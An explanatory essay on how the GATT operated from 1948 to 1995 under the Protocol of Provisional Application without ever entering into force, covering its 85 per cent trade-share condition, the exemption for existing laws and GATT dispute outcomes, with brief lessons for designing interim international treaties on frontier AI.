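# Provisional application of the GATT and what it implies for interim AI safety treaties

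## How did the GATT come to operate without entering into force?

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) was a trade treaty. Twenty-three governments settled its text at Geneva on 30 October 1947. Governments that joined promised to keep customs duties at or below the levels in published schedules, and to give each other's goods any advantage they gave to another country's goods. The GATT supplied the rules for much of world trade from 1 January 1948 to 31 December 1995. The World Trade Organization (WTO) took over its work in 1995.

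The GATT was never in force during those 48 years. A treaty enters into force when the conditions it sets are met, and from then on it binds the states that have consented to it. The GATT's conditions were never met, so governments instead applied it under a much shorter agreement of the same date, the Protocol of Provisional Application. Provisional application means applying all or part of a treaty, by agreement, before it enters into force.

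The WTO inherited the GATT's records, and *Institutions and Procedure*, a chapter of its guide to GATT practice, states that the agreement "has never entered into force". Other official publications are less clear. The preface to GATT's *The Text of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (1986) states that the agreement came "into force on 1 January 1948", but the next paragraph accurately describes every member as applying it "provisionally".

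### The life of a treaty, with the GATT as the example

After negotiating a treaty's text, delegates fix it so that nobody can alter it. DIRCO, the South African foreign ministry, calls this step adoption and lists voting, initialling and signing among the ways to do it. The GATT talks ran from 10 April to 30 October 1947. On the last day, the delegates signed a Final Act, a formal record of the conference, with the text of the agreement attached.

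Signing a treaty does not usually oblige a state to carry it out. Where a treaty requires ratification, signature "does not establish consent to be bound", according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. In the meantime, a signatory must still act in good faith and not defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The GATT's signatories had promised even less than usual, because the Final Act only authenticated the texts and expressly preserved each government's freedom of action in the wider trade talks to follow.

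Ratification is the formal act by which a state agrees to be bound by a treaty, often after a vote in its legislature. Some treaties, including the GATT, call this act acceptance, which has the same legal effect, according to the treaty glossary of WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property. Liberia deposited an acceptance on 17 May 1950, according to a footnote in the United Nations' *General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (1950), the official printing of the treaty. The acceptance was to take effect on the day the GATT entered into force, so it never took effect.

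A treaty enters into force only when the number, share or list of states it specifies has accepted it. The GATT required acceptance by governments that together accounted for 85 per cent of the signatories' foreign trade, but acceptances never reached that threshold.

States apply a treaty provisionally when they agree, in the treaty itself or in a separate document, to start applying its terms between signature and entry into force. Article 25 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers the practice, though the GATT was already two decades old by then. A government that applies a treaty provisionally has consented to do so, even though the treaty is not in force. Governments that have agreed neither to the treaty nor to its provisional application are non-parties, and no arrangement among the others changes that.

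### Why the negotiators did not want to wait

The GATT grew out of plans for an International Trade Organization (ITO), which the United States and Britain wanted after the Second World War to stand beside the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. The ITO's founding treaty, later known as the Havana Charter, was to cover employment, commodity agreements, investment and restrictive business practices as well as trade. Because negotiating all that would take years, the United States proposed in November 1946 that the main trading nations start bargaining over tariffs immediately, in parallel with the charter talks, according to *70th Anniversary of the GATT* (Santana, 2017), a history by a member of the WTO secretariat that draws on the negotiators' papers. *General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (McRae, 2021), a legal introduction written for the United Nations, likewise says that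 the smaller agreement was meant to bring early gains.

The plan had each country negotiate with the principal suppliers of each product, and then extend the best terms it had offered anyone to the whole group. Tariff cuts alone would not have been enough, because a government could lower a duty and then ban the import. The agreement therefore needed some general rules on trade, and to save time the negotiators copied most of them from the draft Charter. They expected the agreement to be replaced soon. Once the Charter was in force, the ITO was to take over the tariff cuts, and the Charter's own rules would replace the copied ones. Article XXIX of the October 1947 text of the GATT provided for this.

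The tariff bargaining went quickly. It produced 45,000 concessions on about $10 billion of trade, a fifth of the world total, according to the WTO's *The GATT years*, a short official history. The legal side was harder. By May 1947 negotiators had begun to worry about how long national legislatures would take to approve the results. On 18 June two UN officials, Julio Lacarte Muró and Alan Renouf, sent the delegations a questionnaire asking what each government would have to do at home to bring the agreement into force and, in particular, to put the tariff cuts into effect.

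*More GATT Negotiating History* (Santana 2017) reports that most governments said both steps needed parliamentary approval and a formal acceptance, which could take several months. Only a handful, among them Chile and the customs union of Syria and Lebanon, could apply the tariff cuts without a vote. The Dutch also objected that parliaments would have to approve many of the same provisions twice, because the Charter would contain them too. They let the matter drop, but the objection was fair, and in 1989 a dispute panel reviewing the drafting history found much the same concern behind the Protocol. The panel, quoted in the WTO's *Provisional Application of the General Agreement*, said that changing national law in 1947 would have delayed acceptance and could have prejudged the talks on the Charter.

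The working party in charge of the tariff talks also had a political reason for haste. It wanted to give the world "early proof" of the talks' benefits, so its draft of the GATT included an article on provisional application. In August 1947 the delegates turned that article into a separate protocol.

The governments also changed what they would sign. Renouf had doubted that many delegates had enough authority from home to sign a treaty. Their general accreditation to the conference allowed them to sign a Final Act, so the governments signed one and attached the GATT to it. Signing the Final Act closed the text to further changes, while signing the separate Protocol committed a government to apply it.

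### Eight signatures by 15 November

In paragraph 1 of the Protocol, eight governments undertook to apply the GATT provisionally from 1 January 1948, provided that all eight had signed by 15 November 1947. They were Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States. The UN Secretary-General was also to release the texts on 18 November only if all eight had signed.

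The list reflected soundings during the summer, which had shown that eight "key" countries could sign at once, while Brazil, Cuba, New Zealand, Norway, South Africa and Southern Rhodesia would need longer. Six of the eight signed on 30 October, and Australia and France signed during the extra fortnight. Both appear in the United Nations list of governments applying the GATT from 1 January 1948, so the condition was met.

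The Protocol needed eight signatures to take effect, so the six of 30 October, which Santana writes were the ones that really mattered, would not have been enough. The requirement protected each large trader from cutting its tariffs while a rival waited. It was also far easier to meet than the GATT's own condition for entry into force, because it called for signatures within 16 days rather than acceptances that might first need parliamentary approval.

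The eight governments promised to apply only two parts of the agreement in full: Part I, which contained the tariff schedules and the rule of equal treatment, and Part III, which dealt mostly with procedure. They had to follow Part II, which contained the rules borrowed from the Charter, only as far as their existing legislation allowed. A government whose statutes conflicted with Part II could therefore sign without changing them.

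Fourteen of the other signatories of the Final Act signed the Protocol by the deadline of 30 June 1948, and most began applying the agreement 30 days after they signed. Cuba began on 1 January with the first eight governments, Czechoslovakia followed in April and China in May, and most of the rest began in July. By the end of July, 22 of the 23 signatories of the Final Act were applying the GATT.

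Chile was the exception. It had told the organisers in 1947 that it could apply the tariff cuts without a parliamentary vote, but it missed the deadline. (Syria and Lebanon, which had given the same answer, were among the last to begin applying the agreement, so the need for a vote cannot have been the only cause of delay.) On 7 September 1948 the governments applying the agreement decided that a state in Chile's position was not a party and would have to apply to join. Chile joined under a special protocol and began to apply the GATT on 16 March 1949, more than 16 months after its delegate had signed the Final Act. Provisional application let the other governments apply the agreement before it entered into force, but it neither benefited nor bound a government that had not agreed to it.

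### How the stopgap outlived the Charter

The conference to finish the Charter opened in Havana on 21 November 1947, and the more than 50 countries taking part agreed on a text in March 1948. The United States government had been one of the main forces behind the project, but the most serious opposition was in the US Congress. In 1950 the administration announced that it would not ask Congress to approve the Charter, and the ITO never came into existence. The historian Richard Toye, in *The International Trade Organization*, also gives domestic American opposition as the chief reason the Charter failed.

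This left the GATT without the institution meant to absorb it. It had no secretariat and borrowed one from the interim commission that governments had set up to prepare for the ITO. The WTO records that governments agreed in 1954–55 on an Organization for Trade Cooperation to administer the GATT, but too few of them accepted it. They also discussed several times whether to move to definitive application, which would have meant applying the GATT as a treaty in force. McRae's claim that nobody tried to turn the GATT into a permanent agreement until the talks that created the WTO is therefore too strong.

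Membership still grew. Article XXXII of the GATT defined its members, called contracting parties, to include governments applying the agreement under the Protocol, so provisional members had full standing from the start. A newcomer negotiated a protocol of accession on the same terms as in 1947, applying the GATT provisionally and Part II only as far as its existing laws allowed. Nine states, including Haiti and Italy, began to apply the GATT in this way between January and May 1950 under a joint protocol drawn up at Annecy in France. Former colonies could instead succeed at independence to the terms that the colonial power had accepted for their territory, as Indonesia had done by February 1950.

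A contracting party could leave on sixty days' notice, however it had joined. The WTO's *Analytical Index of the GATT* lists 128 contracting parties as of 1 January 1995.

### The end of the GATT of 1947

The agreement that created the WTO opened for signature at Marrakesh on 15 April 1994 and entered into force on 1 January 1995. It reissued the original GATT text, with later amendments and decisions, as the "GATT 1994", and left out the Protocol of Provisional Application. WTO members were now definitively bound by rules that governments had applied provisionally since 1948.

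On 8 December 1994 the contracting parties decided to let the GATT of 1947 and the WTO agreement run side by side for a time, because some of them still had to complete their ratification of the WTO agreement and a sudden end to the GATT would have left them outside both systems. The instruments through which they applied the GATT would terminate one year after the WTO agreement entered into force. The contracting parties could postpone that date by up to a further year "in the light of unforeseen circumstances".

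They did not use it. In *Old GATT, Unsolved Problems, Now a History*, Raghavan (1995) reported from Geneva on the contracting parties' short last session on 12 December 1995, with the agreement due to expire at the end of the month. A 1997 WTO Appellate Body ruling on Brazilian duties on desiccated coconut also treated the GATT of 1947 as having continued until 31 December 1995. The Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, lists 1 January 1996 as the termination date in its entry *General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* and leaves the space for entry into force empty. The two dates agree if 31 December was the last day of application. The WTO's short history counts 47 years rather than 48 because it stops at the end of 1994, just before the WTO took over.

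Raghavan reported that governments failed to agree on carrying the GATT's unfinished business into the WTO, and that many pending disputes and unimplemented panel rulings therefore lapsed when the GATT ended.

Provisional application appeals to people designing agreements to limit frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) because it can be fast. The Protocol was applied two months after it was signed, whereas the GATT itself never entered into force. But the Protocol could start only because all eight governments it named had signed, and an AI agreement may have to begin without one of the states that matter most.

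## How did the 85 per cent condition work, and why was it never met?

Eight signatures were enough to start provisional application, but entry into force required much more. Annex H of the GATT listed governments with a percentage beside each name. Under Article XXVI, the GATT would enter into force thirty days after governments whose percentages added up to 85 had deposited formal acceptances, and only among those that had accepted it. The WTO's *Article XXVI Acceptance, Entry into Force and Registration*, a chapter of its guide to GATT practice, prints the article's final wording, with the condition in paragraph 6.

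The percentages were shares of the listed governments' combined foreign trade, not of world trade. A listed government's trade with unlisted countries counted towards its share, but the calculation left out the unlisted countries' own totals. A government not on the list could also accept the GATT, but its acceptance did not count towards the 85 per cent needed to bring the agreement into force.

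### The lists of 1947 and 1955

The original Annex H, reproduced by Papers Past, the National Library of New Zealand's online archive, had twenty entries for the 23 signatories of the Final Act, because Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands shared one entry and Syria and Lebanon another. The trade shares were averages of figures for 1938 and the latest twelve months on record, and they included the trade of most colonies. India and Pakistan had a joint figure and were to agree how to divide it.

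The eight governments named in the Protocol held 81.6 per cent in this table. If all eight had accepted the GATT itself, the total would still have been 3.4 points short of 85 per cent, and no single remaining entry was large enough to close the gap. Under the 1947 text, as worded in Papers Past, the GATT also could not enter into force until governments had reached any agreement needed under Article XXIX, which dealt with the handover to the Havana Charter.

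At first the contracting parties updated the condition as though they expected to meet it. In 1949 they amended Article XXVI because a dependent territory with its own customs regime could have held up the acceptance of the country responsible for it by withholding consent. In 1955 they agreed on a new Annex H, with 34 entries based on average trade in 1949–53. They dropped China, which had withdrawn from the GATT in 1950, and added countries including West Germany, Italy and Sweden.

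The new table had two columns. Column I would apply if acceptances reached the threshold before Japan joined; otherwise Column II, which included Japan, would apply. Japan joined later in 1955, so Column II applied. The fourteen largest entries were as follows.

| Entry | Share in 1947 list (%) | Share in 1955 list, Column II (%) | Running total, 1955 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25.2 | 20.1 | 20.1 |
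| United Kingdom | 25.7 | 19.8 | 39.9 |
| France | 9.4 | 8.5 | 48.4 |
| Canada | 7.2 | 6.5 | 54.9 |
| West Germany | not listed | 5.2 | 60.1 |
| Netherlands | 10.9 with Belgium-Luxembourg | 4.6 | 64.7 |
| Belgium-Luxembourg | see Netherlands | 4.2 | 68.9 |
| Australia | 3.2 | 3.0 | 71.9 |
| Italy | not listed | 2.8 | 74.7 |
| Brazil | 2.8 | 2.4 | 77.1 |
| India | 3.3 with Pakistan | 2.4 | 79.5 |
| Sweden | not listed | 2.4 | 81.9 |
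| Japan | not listed | 2.3 | 84.2 |
| South Africa | 2.3 | 1.8 | 86.0 |

### Who could block entry into force

Governments could block entry into force only if those staying out together held more than 15 per cent. The United States could do it alone, because the other 33 entries came to 79.9 per cent. The United Kingdom could too, because its absence left 80.2 per cent. France and Canada could not do it even together, because their combined 15.0 per cent left exactly 85.0, which was enough. Any third government staying out with them would have blocked it.

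Reaching the threshold took at least fourteen entries, since the thirteen largest came to only 84.2 per cent. The twenty smallest, with 14.0 per cent between them, could all have stayed out without preventing the agreement's entry into force. By contrast, the nuclear test ban treaty of 1996 lists 44 states that must all ratify, so each has a veto, however small it is. An AI treaty that counted shares of computing power would be closer to Annex H, with a veto for any state whose share was larger than the total the treaty allowed to stay out.

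The contracting parties also never updated the table after it took effect in October 1957, so Japan still counted for 2.3 per cent in 1990, when it was one of the world's largest traders. Governments that joined after Japan had no weight at all, so by 1995 most contracting parties had no effect on whether the condition was met.

The 85 per cent condition never came close to being met, because only two governments ever accepted the GATT definitively. Liberia, whose acceptance dated from May 1950, was on neither list and withdrew from the GATT on 13 June 1953. Haiti accepted on 7 March 1952, and its 0.1 per cent share in the 1955 list was the highest total ever reached towards the required 85 per cent.

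### Four attempts to reopen the question

Governments gave the matter most attention at a review session in the winter of 1954–55. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the secretariat submitted proposals. The idea was to combine definitive application with the proposed Organization for Trade Cooperation.

The main difficulty was that definitive application would have ended the Protocol's exemption for existing national legislation. On 7 March 1955 the contracting parties therefore agreed unanimously that a government could keep the exemption by attaching a reservation when it accepted the GATT. The reservation covered the same laws as the exemption, which were those in place on 30 October 1947 for the original members and on the date of the accession protocol for most later ones.

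The reservation had no time limit, but a government using it had to submit a list of the main laws it was protecting. The contracting parties would review progress every year, and three years after entry into force they would review the whole position and make recommendations. New Zealand said the purpose was to give governments "a breathing space" to change their laws, and the others agreed.

Too few governments accepted the Organization for Trade Cooperation, and the reservation went unused. In May 1958 the chairman of a GATT committee suggested, as a start, that governments with authority to accept could deposit their instruments of acceptance, and the rest could send in details of the laws they wanted to protect. Some information arrived, but no government deposited an instrument, according to GATT (1965), a note on definitive application by Eric Wyndham White, the head of the secretariat.

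Wyndham White wrote the note to revive the idea. He thought it was time to end an "anomalous situation", partly out of fairness to governments whose laws already complied, which had been entitled to expect the others to catch up without undue delay. He also expected fewer obstacles, since new legislation must have replaced many of the laws of 1947. Governments could still use the 1955 reservation for any that remained. He described the benefits of definitive acceptance in terms of its psychological and political impact and the GATT's standing and authority, without naming a rule that would work better or a dispute that would become easier to settle.

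The contracting parties at first put the item off to their next session. GATT's *Summary Record of the Eleventh Meeting* (1965) shows that Nigeria brought it back on 25 March 1965, the last day of the meeting. Its delegate, Onyia, also spoke of favourable psychological effects, and proposed that a working party study the matter and report in 1966. The meeting agreed, but no acceptances followed.

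The European Economic Community (EEC) made the next attempt in September 1977, at a meeting of the Consultative Group of Eighteen, a small GATT steering body. According to UKMIS Geneva's *GATT* (1977), a telegram from the British mission signed by Bottomley, the EEC's representative professed surprise that the GATT was still applied only provisionally. The representative suggested making it definitive at the end of the Tokyo Round, the trade talks then under way. Bottomley reported support from Japan, Argentina, Brazil and Hungary.

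The Swiss delegate, Arthur Dunkel, was less sure. He wanted the secretariat to explain what provisional status meant, and he doubted that full application was necessary, because some of the codes under negotiation in the Tokyo Round would have the same effect. The United States supported the proposal, with reservations because of its existing legislation. Its delegate agreed that definitive application would have a positive psychological effect but thought an ambitious result in the trade talks would probably have a greater one. He also wanted governments to acknowledge practices that broke the GATT's rules and that the Protocol did not excuse.

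Annex H shows how far the proposal was from success. The EEC's member states held 46.5 per cent in 1977, and Japan and Brazil brought the supporters' total to 51.2 per cent. Argentina, Hungary and Switzerland were not on the list. American acceptance would have raised the total to 71.3 per cent, still well short of the required 85. Without the United States, the proposal would have fallen short even if every other government on the list had accepted.

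By 1990 the Community had changed its approach. GATT's *Draft communication from the European Communities* (1990), dated 26 February, concerned the Protocol of Provisional Application. Raghavan (1990) wrote that the Community wanted to phase out every exemption for existing laws after a short transition period that would be the same for all countries. A government that could not change a law in time could ask for a temporary waiver. The Community called continued use of the exemption "fundamentally inequitable" to countries that had never relied on it or had since brought their laws into line.

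The Community's proposal would have removed the main legal difference between provisional and definitive application while leaving the GATT provisional. At its briefing, the Community could not explain why it was not also asking for entry into force. Some delegates suspected that definitive application would cause trouble for the Community's farm policy and for discriminatory trade rules in some member states.

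### Why so little came of it

American politics is the most obvious explanation, and it was sufficient, because the 85 per cent threshold could not be reached without the United States. Raghavan wrote that Congress did not want its right to legislate on trade curbed. A specific law was also at stake. The GATT allowed a government to put an extra duty on subsidised imports only if they were injuring its own producers, but an older American statute required no proof of injury. The existing legislation clause protected that statute, but accepting the GATT without a reservation would have meant asking Congress to change it.

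But American reluctance does not explain why almost every other government also did nothing, and the need for parliamentary approval does not fully explain it either. Most governments had said in 1947 that they would need a parliamentary vote, yet in October 1957 they completed the separate acceptance procedure for the amendments agreed at the 1954–55 review session, which included the new Annex H. Several governments attached statements to their acceptances, and the contracting parties then declared that those governments could keep limiting their application of the revised Part II to what their old laws allowed. Governments could evidently manage formal acceptances when they wanted the result, and they used them to update the rules while keeping the exemption.

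The exemption for existing laws was valuable to at least some governments. In 1949 a GATT working party examined Brazilian taxes that discriminated against imports and concluded, according to the WTO, that Brazil need not change them as long as it applied the agreement only provisionally. A government in that position stood to lose this protection by accepting the agreement definitively. The 1955 resolution allowed governments to keep their old laws through a reservation, but none used it, so attachment to those laws cannot be the full explanation. It probably still played a part, because the reservation required governments to list the laws and defend them every year, while the Protocol did not. Raghavan reported that very few governments, if any, had ever notified the laws they were protecting under the Protocol.

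The explanation that best fits the record is that governments had nothing practical to gain from definitive entry into force. A contracting party applying the GATT provisionally already had its tariff concessions and full standing in the organisation, and it could leave on sixty days' notice. Registration with the United Nations mattered because, under the UN Charter, a member state cannot rely on an unregistered treaty before UN bodies. Article XXVI authorised registration once the agreement entered into force, but the United Nations registered the GATT on 30 May 1950 without waiting for that.

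Apart from Wyndham White's point about fairness, the advocates of definitive application offered little more than psychological arguments. Even his point concerned national laws, which governments could deal with separately. Dunkel's doubts in 1977 turned out to have some basis. After the Tokyo Round, the United States began to apply the injury test to countries that had signed the new subsidies code, but not to others, so the signatories gained one of the main benefits of definitive application without it.

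Many people had also stopped noticing the difference between provisional application and entry into force. Even Wyndham White, in his note arguing for bringing the agreement into force, began by stating that it "has been in force for seventeen years".

Between 1948 and 1994, a contracting party lost almost nothing by continuing to apply the GATT provisionally. Governments finally accepted the rules definitively when that was no longer an option. Once the contracting parties had set a date for ending the old arrangement, a government that stayed out of the WTO would have lost its place in the trading system.

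## What did provisional application require of governments, and what did it achieve?

A government that applied the GATT provisionally had to meet most of the treaty's obligations to its partners. The Protocol made an exception only for Part II, which governments had to apply "to the fullest extent not inconsistent with existing legislation".

### The duties, part by part

Part I consisted of two articles. Article I, the most-favoured-nation rule, required equal treatment, at once and without conditions. Article II held each government to the duties in its tariff schedule. A government could not use an old statute to justify breaking either article, so if its customs law set a duty above the promised level, it had to change the law or use an existing power to lower the duty.

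Even Part I allowed some old arrangements to continue. Britain, France and the Benelux countries could keep the tariff preferences they gave within their empires (Goldstein, Rivers and Tomz, *Institutions in International Relations*, 2007). A note to Article I also treated that article's rules on internal taxes as part of Part II, so governments could keep existing laws that taxed some countries' goods at preferential rates.

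Part III covered accession, amendment, joint decisions and the renegotiation of tariff promises. Part II contained most of the non-tariff rules on how governments could treat imports. Its Article III required national treatment, meaning that internal taxes and regulations could not favor domestic goods over imports. Article XI banned most import quotas, and other articles covered subsidies, anti-dumping duties, emergency restrictions and disputes.

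According to the drafting record in the WTO's guide to GATT practice, the negotiators of 1947 understood the qualification on Part II to mean that the executive had to apply Part II as far as it could without changing or violating existing laws. A minister with discretion therefore had to use it to follow Part II. The qualification did not exempt protective laws that legislatures passed later.

On 11 August 1949, the chairman of the contracting parties ruled that the cut-off for protecting the original members' existing laws was 30 October 1947, the date of the Protocol, rather than the day each government had signed it. A working party gave later members the date of their own accession protocol because it thought the 1947 date might deter them. They would have had to amend laws passed before they finished negotiating, which the founders had not had to do. As a result, West Germany could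 claim protection for a law passed in 1950, but Britain could not.

### Leaving on sixty days' notice

Provisional application let governments leave the GATT more quickly, because it required sixty days' notice instead of the six months in the GATT's own withdrawal article.

The negotiators had agreed at Geneva that the right to withdraw meant "freedom to withdraw the whole arrangement and not part of it". A government that wanted to drop only one tariff concession had to renegotiate with its partners and compensate them instead.

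Only four governments withdrew. The WTO dates China's withdrawal to 5 May 1950, Lebanon's to 25 February 1951, Syria's to 6 August 1951 and Liberia's to 13 June 1953. None of the eight governments named in the Protocol left, and no government left in the four decades after Liberia did. The all-or-nothing rule probably discouraged withdrawal, because a government that withdrew lost its claim to every tariff cut its partners had promised.

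### How rulings narrowed the exemption for old laws

The existing legislation clause did not make clear whether it covered everything a government did under an old law or only what that law required. This mattered because many older statutes gave ministers a general power to restrict imports without requiring them to use it.

A working party settled the question in August 1949, while considering which measures governments had to notify. It decided that the Protocol protected a measure only if the legislation behind it was mandatory "by its terms or expressed intent". The law had to impose requirements on the executive that the executive could not modify by its own action. The American delegate had asked for the reference to intent, to cover laws that were compulsory in purpose but permissive in wording. Brazil's delegate asked whether the test also covered measures the executive took under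 a general authorisation from the legislature. The chairman thought it did not.

Brazil had kept its discriminatory taxes in June 1949 for the same reason. A 1945 law had set the rates, and only the Brazilian Congress could change them. Most members of the working party on those taxes added that Brazil could amend the law later, as long as the absolute difference between the rates on imported and domestic goods did not grow.

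In *Belgian Family Allowances* (1952), a panel looked at how Belgium had applied its law. Belgium charged a levy on foreign goods bought by public bodies, but exempted goods from countries whose family allowance systems met certain requirements. The decree looked mandatory, but Denmark and Norway pointed out that the authorities had already exempted one country that did not fully meet the requirements, and Belgium admitted this. That exemption made it hard to maintain that the law left officials no choice, and the panel was not satisfied that Belgium had proved its claim.

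The mandatory test met more resistance when a large trader had more at stake. Cuba and Chile reserved their positions on it in 1955. Two years later West Germany argued that its agricultural marketing laws required import restrictions on cereals, meat, fats and sugar, and that in any case an old law did not need to be mandatory to qualify. Several delegations replied that the laws required the state to control these imports, not to restrict them. They also warned that if every act under an old law were exempt, Part II would not be binding, and governments could use quotas to cancel the tariff cuts they had promised in Part I. Germany never conceded the point. In 1959 the contracting parties gave it a waiver for certain restrictions, and the text recorded both Germany's claim and its rejection by most of them.

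The most far-reaching ruling, in 1984, concerned the Manufacturing Clause, an 1891 provision of American copyright law that restricted imports of foreign-printed books by American authors. In 1976 Congress set the clause to expire on 1 July 1982. On 13 July 1982 it postponed the expiry, and the European Communities complained.

The panel accepted that a government could amend a protected law without losing the protection, as long as the amendment did not make the law less consistent with the GATT. Congress had never given the law an expiry date before 1976, so the panel thought the Europeans had been entitled to treat the date as a real change of policy, which Congress then reversed by postponing it.

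The United States could still argue that the clause was no more restrictive in 1982 than it had been in 1947. The panel answered that the Protocol opened a "one-way street". It had given governments a temporary dispensation so that they could join without changing their laws, and that purpose did not justify reversing later improvements. Trading partners also needed to rely on those improvements. The Brazilian ruling had compared later changes with the original law, but after 1984 the benchmark was the most GATT-consistent version a government had since adopted.

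A panel on Norwegian restrictions on imported apples and pears set out the full test in 1989. A measure qualified only if it rested on legislation in the formal sense that predated the Protocol and was mandatory. Norway relied mainly on a 1934 act under which the King "can decide" to prohibit imports, which the panel read as a power and not a duty. The panel also noted that Norway had not used the act against apples and pears before 1958. Norway also cited a 1945 joint political programme and a government white paper, but the panel found that neither was legislation and neither dealt with restrictions on apples and pears. The panel was openly reluctant to interpret the Protocol, a stopgap from 1947, more broadly four decades later.

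Thailand lost on similar grounds in 1990, because its tobacco law let officials license cigarette imports. Canada lost twice over the sale of alcohol in its provinces. In the second case, decided in 1992, Canada defended the private sale of domestic beer in Ontario under a law that predated the Protocol. The panel found that this law could cover at most 23 brewery shops, because the legal basis for the other 473 dated from 1980. It rejected the claim for those 23 too, because the old law had permitted the sales but not required them.

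Later in 1992 Canada won a case against the United States over state rules on the distribution of alcohol. The United States argued that old state laws counted as existing legislation, but the panel held that a government relying on the clause had to show that it applied. The panel noted that the United States had accepted the Protocol as an executive agreement, which made the GATT part of federal law, and that federal law generally overrides state law. The United States had not shown that state liquor laws were an exception, so it had not shown that they bound the federal government. The United States let the contracting parties adopt the report but recorded a formal reservation about this part of the reasoning.

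The panel in the Belgian case in effect placed the burden of proof on Belgium, but no panel stated the rule explicitly until forty years later. The drafters of an AI treaty with a similar clause could specify in the text who bears the burden.

Only Brazil, in 1949, won a contested claim to the exemption in the rulings that the WTO's guide describes. That record may make the exemption look weaker than it was, because trading partners had little reason to challenge the strongest claims. The American statute on subsidised imports, probably the most important law that the exemption protected, does not appear among these cases.

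Governments also had no duty to disclose which laws they considered protected. The contracting parties asked for lists in 1955 and 1958. The Norwegian panel later found that Canada, Denmark, West Germany, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States had named laws, although Raghavan doubted whether any government had. Other claims came to light only when another government complained. When Uruguay brought complaints against fifteen countries in 1962, six invoked the clause for measures such as American wheat quotas and Italy's state trading in wheat.

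### States that applied the rules without joining

A colony could apply the GATT through the government that ruled it. At independence, it could take over the terms accepted on its behalf, negotiate its own accession, or drop out. Many new governments wanted time to choose, and the contracting parties did not want trade relations to lapse in the meantime.

The contracting parties dealt with newly independent states through de facto application, which the WTO's *Article XXVI* describes in detail. In November 1957 they recommended that members keep applying the GATT to such a state for a reasonable period, as long as the state did the same for them. In 1960 they set the period at two years, but they then granted every request for more time and removed the limit in 1967.

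A state in this position was expected to follow the GATT's substantive rules and keep to the tariff schedule that the colonial power had accepted for its territory. It was exempt from the procedural duties, so it did not have to notify import restrictions or hold consultations about them. It could send observers to the annual sessions and paid nothing towards the budget.

The new state's rights were also weaker. Each contracting party decided for itself whether to apply the GATT to the new state, and did not have to tell anyone its decision. If the two disagreed over the rules, the new state could not use the GATT's dispute procedure. Goldstein and colleagues think that the new state's lack of a vote mattered little, because the contracting parties rarely voted, and that the economic benefit came from most-favoured-nation treatment.

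De facto application still depended on each government's consent. The secretariat wrote to each government at independence and asked it to confirm that it would reciprocate, and the 1967 recommendation covered only states that did. De facto status expired for Laos and Guinea in the years when it had fixed deadlines.

Governments still negotiating accession had a separate arrangement. Japan traded with willing contracting parties on GATT terms from 1953, two years before it became a member, and Switzerland, Israel, Yugoslavia and Argentina made similar arrangements between 1958 and 1960. These governments exchanged market access as members did, but could not vote or make full use of the dispute procedure.

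### What happened when governments complained

Full contracting parties could bring disputes, although they too were applying the GATT only provisionally. A government that thought another had deprived it of a benefit had to consult that government first. If consultation failed, it could take the matter to the contracting parties, who could make a ruling and, in serious cases, allow it to suspend concessions in return. They usually appointed a panel of three or five experts to examine the case and then decided whether to adopt its report.

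The standard count of these cases comes from *A Statistical Profile of GATT Dispute Settlement Cases* (Hudec, Kennedy and Sgarbossa, 1993), which identified 207 complaints between 1948 and the end of 1989. The count covers every public use of the GATT's procedures for obtaining a legal ruling, including 33 cases brought only under the separate codes of 1979.

Of the 207 complaints, 88 led to a ruling. In another 64, the defending government settled or conceded, and complainants withdrew or abandoned the remaining 55. The complaining government won 68 of the 88 rulings. The authors then traced what the losing government did, and found the result in 67 cases:

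| Result after a ruling for the complainant | Cases | Share of known results |
|---|---|---|
| Measure fully removed in response to the ruling | 37 | 55% |
| Measure fully removed for other reasons | 8 | 12% |
| Partial remedy | 15 | 22% |
| No action by the losing government | 5 | 7% |
| Measure removed only after the complainant gave in to other demands | 2 | 3% |

Hudec and colleagues count the first three results, 60 cases in all, as positive, which gives a success rate of 90 per cent. The rate is 55 per cent if we count only the cases in which the government removed the whole measure because of the ruling. The failures included Nicaragua's complaint about American restrictions on its sugar.

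Both figures cover only disputes that went all the way to a ruling. The study also classifies nine of the 55 withdrawn complaints as failures of the system, because the complainant had a valid case but gave up, believing the procedure would not help. It also notes that formal disputes were only a small part of the GATT's legal system, and that most of what governments did never came before a panel. Still, governments complied at least in part with most of the rulings against them, even though the agreement was not in force.

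*GATT disputes*, published by the WTO in 2018, revised the totals. Secretariat officials searched internal archives as well as public records and found 316 disputes between 1948 and 1995. They dropped some cases from earlier lists and added others, including a complaint by Malawi and a dispute that India and Japan had kept secret. Governments used the system unevenly, bringing 28 disputes in 1955–59, six in 1965–69 and 92 in the last six years. More than half of all disputes began in the GATT's final decade, mostly after the period that Hudec and colleagues studied, so the 90 per cent figure does not describe the busiest years.

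### Did it increase trade?

World trade grew enormously while governments applied the GATT, but that does not show that the GATT caused it. Researchers usually test this with a gravity model, a statistical equation that predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies and the distance between them. They add other influences, such as a shared language or a colonial past, and check whether pairs of GATT members traded more than the equation predicts.

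The economist Andrew Rose applied this method to about 175 countries from 1948 to 1999, with more than 234,000 observations. In his main test, two members traded about 4 per cent less than two outsiders, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. *Do We Really Know that the WTO Increases Trade?* (Rose 2003), the long draft of an article published in 2004, reports 80 estimates of the effect under different assumptions. The median was about 2 per cent, and 39 were negative. Rose called the result "an interesting mystery" and did not conclude that the GATT had been useless.

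Rose suggested two reasons why membership might matter so little. First, the GATT had not made most countries, especially developing ones, lower their trade barriers. Mexico's tariffs averaged 6.4 per cent of imports when it joined in 1986 and 7.1 per cent five years later, according to NBER's *Does the World Trade Organization Actually Promote World Trade?*, a summary of his related work. Second, members often charged outsiders the same tariffs they charged each other.

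Goldstein, Rivers and Tomz replied that Rose had compared the wrong groups. He had counted only formal members as members, so his non-members included many colonies, de facto participants and provisional members that also gave and received GATT treatment. If these territories gained from the rules, counting them as non-members would hide both their gains and those of formal members.

Goldstein and colleagues reclassified them and used a larger dataset of 161 countries and about 382,000 observations from 1946 to 2004. The two years before 1948 gave them a baseline for the founding members, which Rose did not have. They also compared each pair of countries with itself over time, which removes the effect of anything about the pair that stayed constant. When they counted only formal members, they found roughly what Rose had found. With the new classification, two participants traded 43 per cent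 more than two outsiders.

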